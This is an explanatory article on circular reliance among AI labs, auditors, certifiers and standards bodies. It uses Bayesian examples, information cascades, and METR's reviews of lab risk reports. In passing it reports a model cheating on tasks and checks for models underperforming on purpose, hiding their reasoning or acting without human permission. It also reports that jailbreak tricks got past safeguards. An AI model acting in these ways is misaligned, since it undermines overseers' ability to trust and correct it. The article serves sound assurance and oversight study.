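# Circular reliance among auditors, standards bodies and labs in AI assurance

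## What is AI assurance, and who relies on whom?

AI assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system, or the company behind it, by assessing the evidence for that claim. The most important claims come from AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These claims concern severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards hold up against misuse. Few people can check such claims themselves, so a hospital buying access to a model, an insurer pricing a policy and an official enforcing a law all rely on the conclusions of others, who have often relied on another party in turn.

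Reliance here means using another party's conclusion as a reason for one's own, which is ordinary in every technical trade. It becomes a problem when a long chain of approvals leads back to a single test that nobody repeated or, in the extreme case, to the word of the company under assessment. That extreme case is circular reliance, in which a party's claim is supported, through others, by that same party's claim.

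### One claim and where it travels

A lab might claim that a model gives no serious help with building a new biological weapon. Anthropic, one of the leading labs, made a version of this claim in September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", the level at which a model would stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

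A system card is a lab's report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published at release. The lab sets the threshold for judging the test results in a separate document, its safety framework, which is its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks. The same company therefore sets the threshold, runs the tests and reports the results, and it can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a written argument about the level of risk from its models, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's framework.

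A system card resembles the supplier's declaration of conformity used in product safety, in which a manufacturer attests that its own product meets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that such declarations are generally used where failure would have minor consequences, where suitable penalties exist, or where somebody can pull the product from the market. The plainest reason for wanting an outside check on AI is that a wrong answer about biological weapons would have serious consequences.

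SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what an outsider can add. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, ran its own benchmarks on several variants of OpenAI's newest model before release. One early variant, with OpenAI's separate filtering layer switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of hazardous assistance, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in a second line of defence. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's written results could have learned of the gap only if OpenAI had already found and recorded it.

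From here, the example of the biological claim is partly hypothetical. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specific claims or requirements. Suppose one of them reads the system card and a reviewer's report, then issues a certificate. A regulator accepts the certificate as proof of compliance, and a hospital buys the model because the regulator accepted it. The version of the claim that reaches the hospital may well omit the words "with some uncertainty".

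Details about which product was tested can also get lost. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, so a finding about one configuration may not hold for the other. Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57%. Biologists probably welcomed the change, but a certificate issued in October would have described a somewhat different product.

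### The parties, and what each one reads

The hospital's purchase involved only some of the parties in AI assurance. The table gives a fuller list, with the documents or decisions each party produces and the material it typically draws on.

| Party | Produces | Reads or examines |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Test results, safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports | Their own models, outside findings, standards, laws |
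| Outside evaluators | Test reports, reviews of labs' arguments | The model, as far as the lab gives access; the lab's documents and answers |
| Government institutes | Pre-release tests, guidance on measurement | The model, labs' internal documents |
| Standards bodies | Agreed requirements and test methods | Research and industry practice, including labs' frameworks |
| Certifiers | Certificates | Standards, test reports, audit reports |
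| Accreditors | Findings that a certifier or test laboratory is competent and impartial | The certifier's or laboratory's staff, procedures and work |
| Regulators | Rules, approvals, penalties | Labs' filings, audits, certificates |
| Insurers | Policies, prices, exclusions | Audits, certificates, records of past losses |
| Customers | Purchases, their own risk assessments | System cards, certificates, regulators' decisions |

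Government institutes do some of the direct testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that labs fixed before release. Insurers mostly rely on evidence from others. Some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because the risks are novel and poorly understood, and the paper argues that audits would give insurers the data to price those risks. It also argues that an audit of a firm that builds a product on a lab's model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

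ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for assurance work, classifies assessors by their relation to what they assess. First-party work is done by the supplier. Second-party work is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, and third-party work by someone independent of the supplier who has no such interest. A consultant whom the supplier hires and controls still counts as first-party. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. An assessor can fully meet that definition without testing the model, in which case the evidence in its report still comes from the lab.

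### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People use these four words loosely, and much false comfort comes from taking one for another.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. SecureBio's count of refusals is an example. An evaluation produces a measurement, which does not by itself establish whether the model is safe enough. Carnahan and Phelps make the same distinction for product testing, which supplies evidence for an attestation but does not include one.

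An audit is a structured examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Suppose a lab has promised in its safety framework to test every new model before its own staff use it. An auditor might obtain the test logs and the dates of first use, compare them, and report whether the lab kept the promise. The auditor could do this without testing any models. Brundage and colleagues want "audit", when applied to labs, to have the stricter meaning of rigorous third-party verification of a lab's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information.

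Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, the former international association of accreditors, gives the ISO/IEC 27001 programme for information security management as one example. A lab with that certificate has satisfied a certifier about how it manages information security, but the certificate doesn't cover whether the lab's model can help someone build a weapon.

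Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier or test laboratory is competent and impartial. For example, an accreditor might assess a firm that issues ISO/IEC 27001 certificates against the international requirements for such firms. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues for something similar in AI, on the grounds that even a rigorous evaluation falls short if nobody has reason to trust the evaluator's competence and impartiality. An accreditation programme for auditors of AI labs was still only a recommendation when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

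Of these four activities, only evaluation necessarily brings somebody into contact with the model.

### Four patterns of reliance

We can draw the hospital's purchase as a graph in which each arrow means "relies on". An arrow to the model means somebody observed the model directly.

```
customer → regulator → certifier → outside reviewer
outside reviewer → system card → lab's test → model
outside reviewer → reviewer's own test → model
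insurer → system card → lab's test → model
certifier → accreditor
```

Strictly, the arrows connect claims, and the parties' names are shorthand. Two firms can rely on each other for different things without the reasoning being circular.

In reliance with re-performance, an assessor reads a result and also repeats the check behind it. Brundage and colleagues build this into their scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which ranks audits by how little they take on trust from the lab. At the second level, auditors rerun a sample of the lab's internal evaluations to confirm that the lab conducted them as described. In an older example, the US Federal Communications Commission leaves the certification of radio transmitters to private firms but, as Carnahan and Phelps describe, requires those firms to take samples from suppliers or the marketplace, check them against the requirements and report every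 year. Rerunning a lab's test will expose a misreported score, but a badly designed test will give the auditor the same misleading result it gave the lab.

Without the reviewer's own test, the graph becomes an unchecked chain, in which each party relies on the one before and none repeats the original check. For example, the lab's staff might mark the model's answers with a faulty key that makes the model look weaker than it is. The reviewer then quotes the score, the certifier cites the reviewer, and the regulator files the certificate, and none of them catches the error.

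A milder form can develop inside one lab over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, again concluded that the company's model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic had tested the new model, but it also based its conclusion partly on Opus 5.5 differing only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and not improving on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. The second card thus reported new measurements but reused the first card's judgment about which weaknesses disqualify a model, so any error in that judgment would affect both cards.

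Several assessments can also depend on the same piece of evidence. Suppose an insurer, a regulator and a hospital's risk committee each approve a model after reading its system card. All three approvals rest on the same set of tests, so a faulty marking key would undermine all of them. How much their agreement should raise anyone's confidence depends on whether the assessors could have erred separately, and readers do not always have the information to judge this. Turner (2026) shows with excerpts in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the card presents OpenAI's internal biology tests beside one from an outside firm, Sequitur Research, with labels that let a reader tell them apart. But Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice up to December 2025, found that some labs mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms or left out their names.

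Reliance becomes circular when it leads back to where it started. Suppose a lab sets a danger threshold in its safety framework. A standards committee, looking for existing practice, copies the threshold into a standard. The lab then cites its compliance with the standard as evidence that the threshold is sound. The lab may well comply, but no one has produced any evidence about whether the threshold is sound.

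Some arrangements look circular but draw on evidence from outside the circle. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, drew on information from Anthropic for its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic then printed the summary in its own system card. But METR also had direct access to the model, and whatever it learned that way did not rely on what Anthropic told it. Accreditation bodies, at the top of the hierarchy, attest to their own compliance with the relevant standard. Carnahan and Phelps note that these bodies also use peer assessment, in which staff from one body evaluate another. If two accreditors approve each other, their reasoning is not circular as long as each has really examined the other's work. It becomes circular if either approves the other in exchange for its own approval.

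### Why people rely on each other anyway

The first reason to rely on outside assessors is their expertise. SecureBio used virologists for part of its testing, and most buyers of AI systems do not employ virologists who also know how to elicit a model's best performance. Brundage and colleagues argue that shared assessments let organisations adopt AI without each having to build that expertise, and that they reduce the cost of due diligence for the organisations that are furthest behind.

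The time an audit takes matters as much as its cost. An audit at the second of the four assurance levels takes months at least. If a hundred customers each commissioned a two-month audit of the same model, the lab would have to host more than sixteen years of audits. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks.

Confidentiality is another reason to rely on auditors. Some of the best evidence about a model should not circulate, such as customer data or details of how someone might misuse the model to make a weapon. Giving every interested party access to it would be risky, but a small number of auditors can read it under strict terms and report a conclusion.

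Repeating sound work is also wasteful, and international trade has long tried to avoid it. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the worldwide arrangements under which countries recognise each other's accreditations. *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". World Trade Organization rules encourage members to accept one another's assessment results, provided, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, that the accepting country is satisfied that the foreign procedures offer assurance equivalent to its own. This kind of reliance is deliberate and depends on a condition that someone can check.

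Even a lab's assessment of itself deserves some weight. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that self-assessments benefit from access to the relevant material and will often be the starting point for independent work. But the agency thought they were unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

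The objection is to reliance that readers cannot see or that they count twice. A hospital's purchasing officer may have a system card, a reviewer's summary and a certificate on file, and reasonably take them for three reasons to trust the model. The documents may rest on three separate examinations of the model or on only one, and they would look much the same either way. To find out, the officer would have to ask who ran the tests behind each document, on which configuration and when, and what its writers took from the lab.

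## When does a second assessment add evidence?

A second favourable report on a model adds evidence to the extent that it would have been less likely if the model were unsafe. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the chance of seeing a result if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A result with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

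### What a pass is worth

Suppose the hospital's purchasing officer is 70% confident that a model is safe, and that 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass a test. (The figures are invented, and treating "safe" as yes-or-no is a simplification.) A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.17. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the officer multiplies the odds by this ratio. One pass raises the odds from 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, to 7.39 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

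Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like this one, 700 are safe, and 665 of those pass. The other 300 are unsafe, and 90 of those pass. So 755 models pass, and 665 of them, or 88%, are safe.

Suppose two more assessors run tests of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first. After the second test, about 632 safe models and 27 unsafe ones still have a clean record, so the probability that a model with a clean record is safe is about 96%. After the third, roughly 600 safe models and 8 unsafe ones remain, and the probability is about 98.7%. But if the second and third assessors only read the first report and repeat its conclusion, all 755 models have three passes, 90 of them are still unsafe, and the probability stays at 88%.

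The extra tests were useful because they failed some models. Of the 245 models that fail this test, 210 are unsafe, so a single fail should lower the officer's confidence that a model is safe from 70% to about 14%. An assessor who only reads the first report can never find a failure that the first assessor missed.

The officer would need to know how often unsafe models pass. For severe risks, that rate is hard to measure because doing so requires a set of models already known to be dangerous. The arithmetic is useful for comparing arrangements, but it can't be used to determine how safe an actual model is.

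### Assessors who check some of the time

Most real assessors fall somewhere between retesting everything and copying everything. Suppose the second assessor retests with probability q and otherwise repeats the first pass, and that the officer can't tell which happened. If the model is safe, the second assessor reports a pass with probability (1 − q) + 0.95q, which simplifies to 1 − 0.05q. If the model is unsafe, the probability is (1 − q) + 0.3q, or 1 − 0.7q. The second pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of

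(1 − 0.05q) / (1 − 0.7q)

| Chance of a retest (q) | Ratio of the second pass | Probability of "safe" after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 88.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 91.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.18 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 3.17 | 95.9% |

A second pass from an assessor who retests one model in five raises the probability by less than 1.5 percentage points, because about 82% of the second passes this assessor issues are copies. If each report stated whether the assessor had retested, the officer could ignore the copies and give real retests full weight. The probability would then be 88% after a copy and 96% after a retest. Including this statement would take the assessor no extra work, though it might be embarrassing.

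A fail from the same assessor deserves full weight, even if that assessor rarely tests, because only a retest could have produced it. After one pass followed by one independent fail, the officer's estimate is about 35%.

The formula also applies to an assessor who hides some failures. Suppose the assessor retests every model but reports each failure it finds only with probability q, and otherwise issues a pass. The chances of a reported pass are the same as before. An assessor who tests every model and reports one failure in five therefore gives the officer no more evidence than one who tests a fifth of the models and copies the rest. Independent evidence has to come from someone free to report a bad result, and technical skill cannot make up for the lack of that freedom.

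Besides adding a second report, spot checks can make the lab's first report more accurate, a benefit the calculation leaves out. A lab that knows auditors will rerun some of its evaluations, but cannot predict which, has a reason to report all its results accurately.

### Honest tests that make the same mistake

Two assessors can each run a real test and still tell the officer little more than one would. Let p be the miss rate, the chance that a test passes an unsafe model, and let r be the correlation between the two tests' misses. If r is 0 the misses are unrelated, and if it is 1 they always coincide. Once the first test has missed, the second misses with probability p + r(1 − p). Multiplying by p gives the chance that both miss:

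p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two tests each miss 30% of unsafe models, the probability that both miss the same unsafe model is 0.09 when the correlation between their misses is 0, 0.195 when it is 0.5, and 0.30 when it is 1. Out of 300 unsafe models, 27 pass both tests in the first case and 58 or 59 in the second. In the third case, 90 pass both, because the second test catches none of the models that the first missed.

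This is the partial-checking formula in another form. Retesting with probability q has the same effect as a correlation of 1 − q, provided the correlation applies to safe models too. So an evaluator who tests every model, but with methods whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the lab's, adds as little evidence as one who retests one model in five and copies the lab's result for the rest. Asking the evaluators about their work would reveal the copying but not the correlation, because both correlated assessors can truthfully say that they ran their own tests.

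*Belief Dependence*, Barnett's philosophical paper on how to count agreeing opinions, describes a case in which millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person, Dawn, uses head movements, which are also 90% reliable. If the millions call a particular bird male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Even if the millions never met or copied each other, anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would agree.

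For AI tests, the shared method might be a public set of questions, the same way of prompting the model, or the same AI system marking the answers. Researchers have measured how much AI models' errors overlap, so r can be estimated from data, at least for automated marking.

Errors can also be negatively correlated. Barnett considers two people with complementary skills, each strong where the other is weak, who rarely or never agree on a wrong answer. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two equally reliable people whose errors are unrelated. If two tests each miss 30% of unsafe models, the correlation between their misses could in principle fall to about −0.43, and no unsafe model would then pass both. A lab choosing its second evaluator from several of similar accuracy would do well to pick the one least like the first.

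### Experts who follow other experts

Philosophers have argued for years about whether a follower's opinion counts at all. Alvin Goldman gave the best-known argument in 2001. His subject was the novice who faces disagreeing experts, cannot judge the evidence directly, and is tempted to side with the larger group. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, set out his calculation. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. The ratio for their joint agreement is the product of two fractions:

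[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)]
× [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

Goldman imagined a guru whose disciples accept whatever the guru believes. If X is the guru and Y is a disciple, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. The second fraction is then 1 ÷ 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand more disciples. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

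Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman saw two ways this could happen. Y might reach the belief by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or Y might look for flaws in X's reasons, which gives Y some chance of rejecting a false claim that X accepted. So a small group of reliable experts who think for themselves can outweigh a large group who do not.

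Coady (2007) made the first major reply in *When experts disagree*, rejecting the principle behind this argument as not true in general. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, explains that the reply depends on "meta-expertise", the ability to tell who the experts are. Followers with this ability are selective, so their choice of whom to follow is informative. Alves and Posselt give the example of weather forecasting, where people who would make poor forecasters may be good judges of forecasters.

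Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. As Barnett reports it, she distinguished followers who parrot a source from those who depend on it "autonomously", which means assessing the source's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with what they already believe. She thought autonomous followers add support even when their belief rests completely on the source. She thought parroting followers add none because they are irrational, so no special rule about dependence was needed.

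Barnett answers her with an example from an exam. Chad copies Beth's solution to a logic problem, and the question is whether his agreement makes Beth's answer more credible. Barnett asks how predictable Chad's answer was, given Beth's, before anyone saw it. If Chad copies blindly, or always "double-checks" but never changes anything, his agreement was certain and adds no evidence. If he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake, his agreement adds some. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. Beth's answer alone then warrants about 83% confidence, Beth's answer with Chad's agreement about 91%, and agreement between two fully independent solvers about 96%.

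Suppose a reviewer who reads a lab's report without access to the model would notice half of the cases in which the lab has wrongly passed an unsafe model, and would never object to a sound pass. The reviewer's approval would raise the officer's confidence that the model is safe from 88% to about 94%. Approval from the assessor who retests one model in five would raise it much less, so careful reading can add more evidence than occasional testing. Reviewers may catch fewer than half of these errors, though, because some leave no trace in the report. For example, a reviewer can see that a control experiment is missing but may not be able to detect a faulty marking key.

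Barnett also considers the case most favorable to Coady and Lackey, in which Chad doesn't check Beth's answer but satisfies himself that she is good at logic. An onlooker who learns that Chad approved of Beth has a reason to trust her answer. But once the onlooker knows this, the fact that Chad copied the answer adds no evidence. His opinion of Beth would have been just as useful if he had missed the exam.

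So Coady and Lackey are right that a discerning follower contributes evidence, and it is evidence about the source. An accreditor contributes this kind of evidence. Suppose the officer thinks there is an 80% chance that an evaluator runs the test properly and a 20% chance that it passes everything. One pass then raises the officer's confidence from 70% to only about 84%. An accreditor who establishes beyond doubt that the evaluator runs the test properly raises it to 88%, the figure for a test known to be good. Further accreditors cannot raise it above that, however carefully they work, but a second independent test would raise it to 96%.

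Goldman's algebra still holds. A follower who tends to pick good sources is more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one, at least while the officer is unsure how good the source is, and so is not a non-discriminating reflector. How often followers have this skill is still disputed. Alexandra accepts Coady's case about scientists but rejects his parallel claim that a rumour generally deserves more belief as it spreads, because people may pass on a falsehood that fits their other shared false beliefs. Alexandra notes research finding that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, in settings where the hearers have a stake in the truth, several people hold relevant information and everyone knows who is unreliable. Whether a chain of AI assessors resembles a workplace in these respects has to be settled case by case.

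### Information cascades

Evidence can also be lost after people collect it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) begins with the example of an academic paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper will lean towards rejection, because no referee can judge quality perfectly. A third referee who knows of two rejections will lean further. An informational cascade begins when earlier decisions outweigh any evidence a person could have, so it is sensible to follow the others whatever that evidence shows.

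Their basic model also applies to hospitals deciding one after another whether to adopt an AI system. Good and bad systems are equally common. Each hospital runs a private trial that correctly indicates whether the system is good or bad 75% of the time. The hospital sees what earlier hospitals decided but not their trial results, and it tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first hospital has only its own trial to go on, so its decision reveals the result. Suppose it adopts. If the second hospital's trial is also favourable, it adopts too. If the trial is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and the second hospital tosses a coin.

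The third hospital sees that two others have adopted the system. The second adoption may have been decided by a coin toss, but together the two still favour the system by a ratio of 4.2. An unfavourable result in the third hospital's own trial would count against the system by a ratio of only 3. That would leave a ratio of 1.4 in favour, or a 58% chance that the system is good, so the third hospital adopts the system whatever its own trial shows.

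The fourth hospital can work out that the third would have adopted in any case, so it learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third, as is every hospital after it. A thousand adoptions may therefore rest on one favourable trial and a coin toss, even though every hospital ran a trial and reasoned correctly.

Cascades in this model start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the chance of a cascade starting within ten decisions is above 99.9%, even when private evidence is barely better than guessing. Cascades are also often wrong. When each trial is 75% accurate, the eventual cascade is correct about 81% of the time, which is hardly better than the 75% a hospital would achieve by relying on its own trial. If eleven hospitals had each voted according to their own results, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

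The most direct remedy is to publish the evidence along with the decision. When later hospitals can see earlier trials, each new result adds to the shared evidence even if the hospital that produced it was following the others, and a long enough run of bad results will change the prevailing opinion. A certificate that says only "meets the standard" is more likely to start a cascade than a system card with detailed results, because a reader who doubts the card's conclusion can examine the results. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), stresses that learning from others can pool information efficiently, even though cascades can block it altogether.

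New public information can also break a cascade. Because the cascade depends on the first few decisions, even a public signal weaker than one person's private evidence can make people consult their own evidence again. In the 1992 paper's simulations, with 1,000 decisions and 75% accuracy, an average of one public release of information raised the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%. Ten releases raised it to 98%. A possible example in the paper is a village in New Mexico, where the share of farmers growing a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from nothing to 60% in two years. It fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse.

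A better-informed latecomer can also end a cascade, being more inclined to trust private evidence over the crowd. But if the best-informed party decides first, the second defers at once and nobody after that learns anything new. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that society might do better if the least informed decided first, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself. In AI assurance, the lab usually knows the most about a model, and it also announces its conclusion first. A practical substitute for reversing the order is for several evaluators to write down their findings before they see the lab's conclusion or one another's. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a similar arrangement in their 1992 paper, in which nobody sees the early decisions until a whole group has made them.

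### Counting the same evidence twice

The hospitals in a cascade know that the later decisions carry no information, but real readers may not. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, a failure they call persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on group opinion depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. A widely quoted source gets extra weight because people hear its opinion by many routes and treat each repetition as new information.

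The purchasing officer makes this mistake by treating three reports of one test as three tests, and so believes the chance that the model is safe is 98.7% when the evidence supports 88%. Of the 755 models that passed the original test, the officer would expect about 10 to be unsafe, but 90 are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors relied on the same mortgage ratings, which made a similar mistake easy on a larger scale.

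A reader can correct for persuasion bias by tracing each report to the observations behind it and counting each observation once. This requires records of who took which findings from whom. Without them, even a careful reader can only guess at the overlap. Reading more summaries may even make the bias worse, because each one is another chance to count the same test again.

In a closed loop, a repeated claim returns to the party that first made it. Suppose the lab runs the invented test once, gets a pass, and is 88% confident that the model is safe. A certifier reads the lab's report and issues a certificate without doing any testing. The lab counts the certificate as a second pass and raises its confidence to 96%. The certifier then counts the lab's more confident statement as further evidence and raises its own confidence to 98.7%. Each update multiplies the odds by 3.17, so a few more would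 bring both parties close to certainty, even though only one test has been run. Their confidence would rise just as fast if the model were unsafe and had happened to pass.

This can happen even when both parties are honest. Each treats the other's confidence as new evidence, although Barnett's question would show that it isn't. The lab could have predicted the certificate from its own report. The certifier would have issued it whether the model was safe or the lab's assessment had missed that it was unsafe, so the certificate's likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct probability is still 88% after any number of exchanges.

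A second assessment adds evidence when the assessor can reject a claim on grounds from outside the loop of organizations that rely on one another. For example, before adopting a lab's danger threshold, a standards committee might ask its own biologists to look for weapons work that a model below the threshold could still assist. If the committee were prepared to reject the threshold on their advice, its approval would add evidence. How much it added would depend on how likely the biologists were to find a flaw that the lab had missed.

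## What do outside evaluators of AI labs check for themselves?

METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose summary Anthropic printed in its Mythos 5.2 system card, usually explains where its evidence came from, so readers can tell how much of a conclusion rests on METR's own observations and how much on what a lab showed or told it. Since 2025, METR has published four kinds of work on AI labs.

| Kind of work | Observed directly | Re-performed | Read or was told |
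|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a lab's own report | Mostly earlier test results of its own | Small details, such as a survey count | The unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews |
| Testing through ordinary access | The model's performance on the evaluator's tasks | None of the lab's tests | The lab's answers to a list of questions |
| Assessment across several labs | The labs' most capable internal models, including their reasoning | None of the labs' tests | Each lab's account of how it uses and monitors AI |
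| Work inside a lab | No unreleased models, in the main example | Calculations on the lab's own scores | Internal data, about 15 interviews |

Evaluators who worked more closely with a lab did not always do more direct testing. In its longest project, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data but never tried the company's unreleased models.

### Reviewing a lab's own report

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from the company's tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell short of a danger threshold.

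METR then used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions the argument depended on. It followed up some answers in writing and others in calls with staff. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. An evaluator has to take the answer to such a question largely on trust. METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist responses.

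Most of METR's own contribution was criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage, citing how easily outsiders could trick it with malicious instructions. METR replied that a model's gullibility is barely any evidence about its competence. Anthropic had also argued that its training for reliability would make it hard for the model to underperform on purpose, but METR pointed out that this training might have covered only short tasks.

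The final version of the review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response to these criticisms. METR agreed that the risk was low. It had some evidence of its own about what several Claude models could do, because it had previously measured how long a task each could complete, but it had not made those measurements for the review.

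In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted goals and conduct, had missed. METR (2026) drew on its own measurements of the model and on the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

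METR added that it was confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That evidence came from outside Anthropic, and a review completed before release could not have included it.

METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic report is the clearest case of an evaluator rejecting a lab's argument. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

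METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research. With only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. A certifier who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be crediting Anthropic for evidence that Anthropic had not supplied.

METR published two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one based on the lab's report as first received and the other on a revised draft, and advised readers to use the first version. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses the lab addressed only after an outsider pointed them out.

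### Testing the model

An evaluator can also test the model directly instead of relying on the lab's report, often with little more access than a paying customer has. METR had somewhat more access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

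METR also asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An evaluator that sets its own tasks may therefore still need information from the lab to interpret the results. For instance, a model that has learned to hide its reasoning could look honest to anyone who reads its written reasoning, and the lab knows much more than an outsider about what the model learned in training.

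Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had redacted from its public report on GPT-5, including details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of the redacted material affected the conclusions. Sato also acknowledged that OpenAI's system card was clearer than METR's report about which variant of GPT-5 METR had tested.

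Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards don't name their outside testers. Those cards are less helpful because a reader can't look up the tester's own account. METR publishes separate summaries of its evaluations, including one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A reader can compare METR's summary with the lab's system card to check whether the lab has left out an awkward result.

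Government institutes also test models themselves, as SecureBio did when it counted refusals. In November 2024, the UK institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get around its safeguards, and publicly known tricks worked in most of the US team's attempts.

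Labs still control much of the access that outside testers depend on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, and have given it access to models and free tokens, the units labs use to measure and charge for use. Free tokens let an evaluator run more tests, but it could lose them if a lab is unhappy with the results.

### Four labs at once

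Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether the AI agents they use internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving.

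METR ran its own evaluations on these models. Because it assessed companies at a point in time, it could include models that no lab had released or described in a system card. But it relied on the labs for much of its information about monitoring, which is hard to test without working inside each company.

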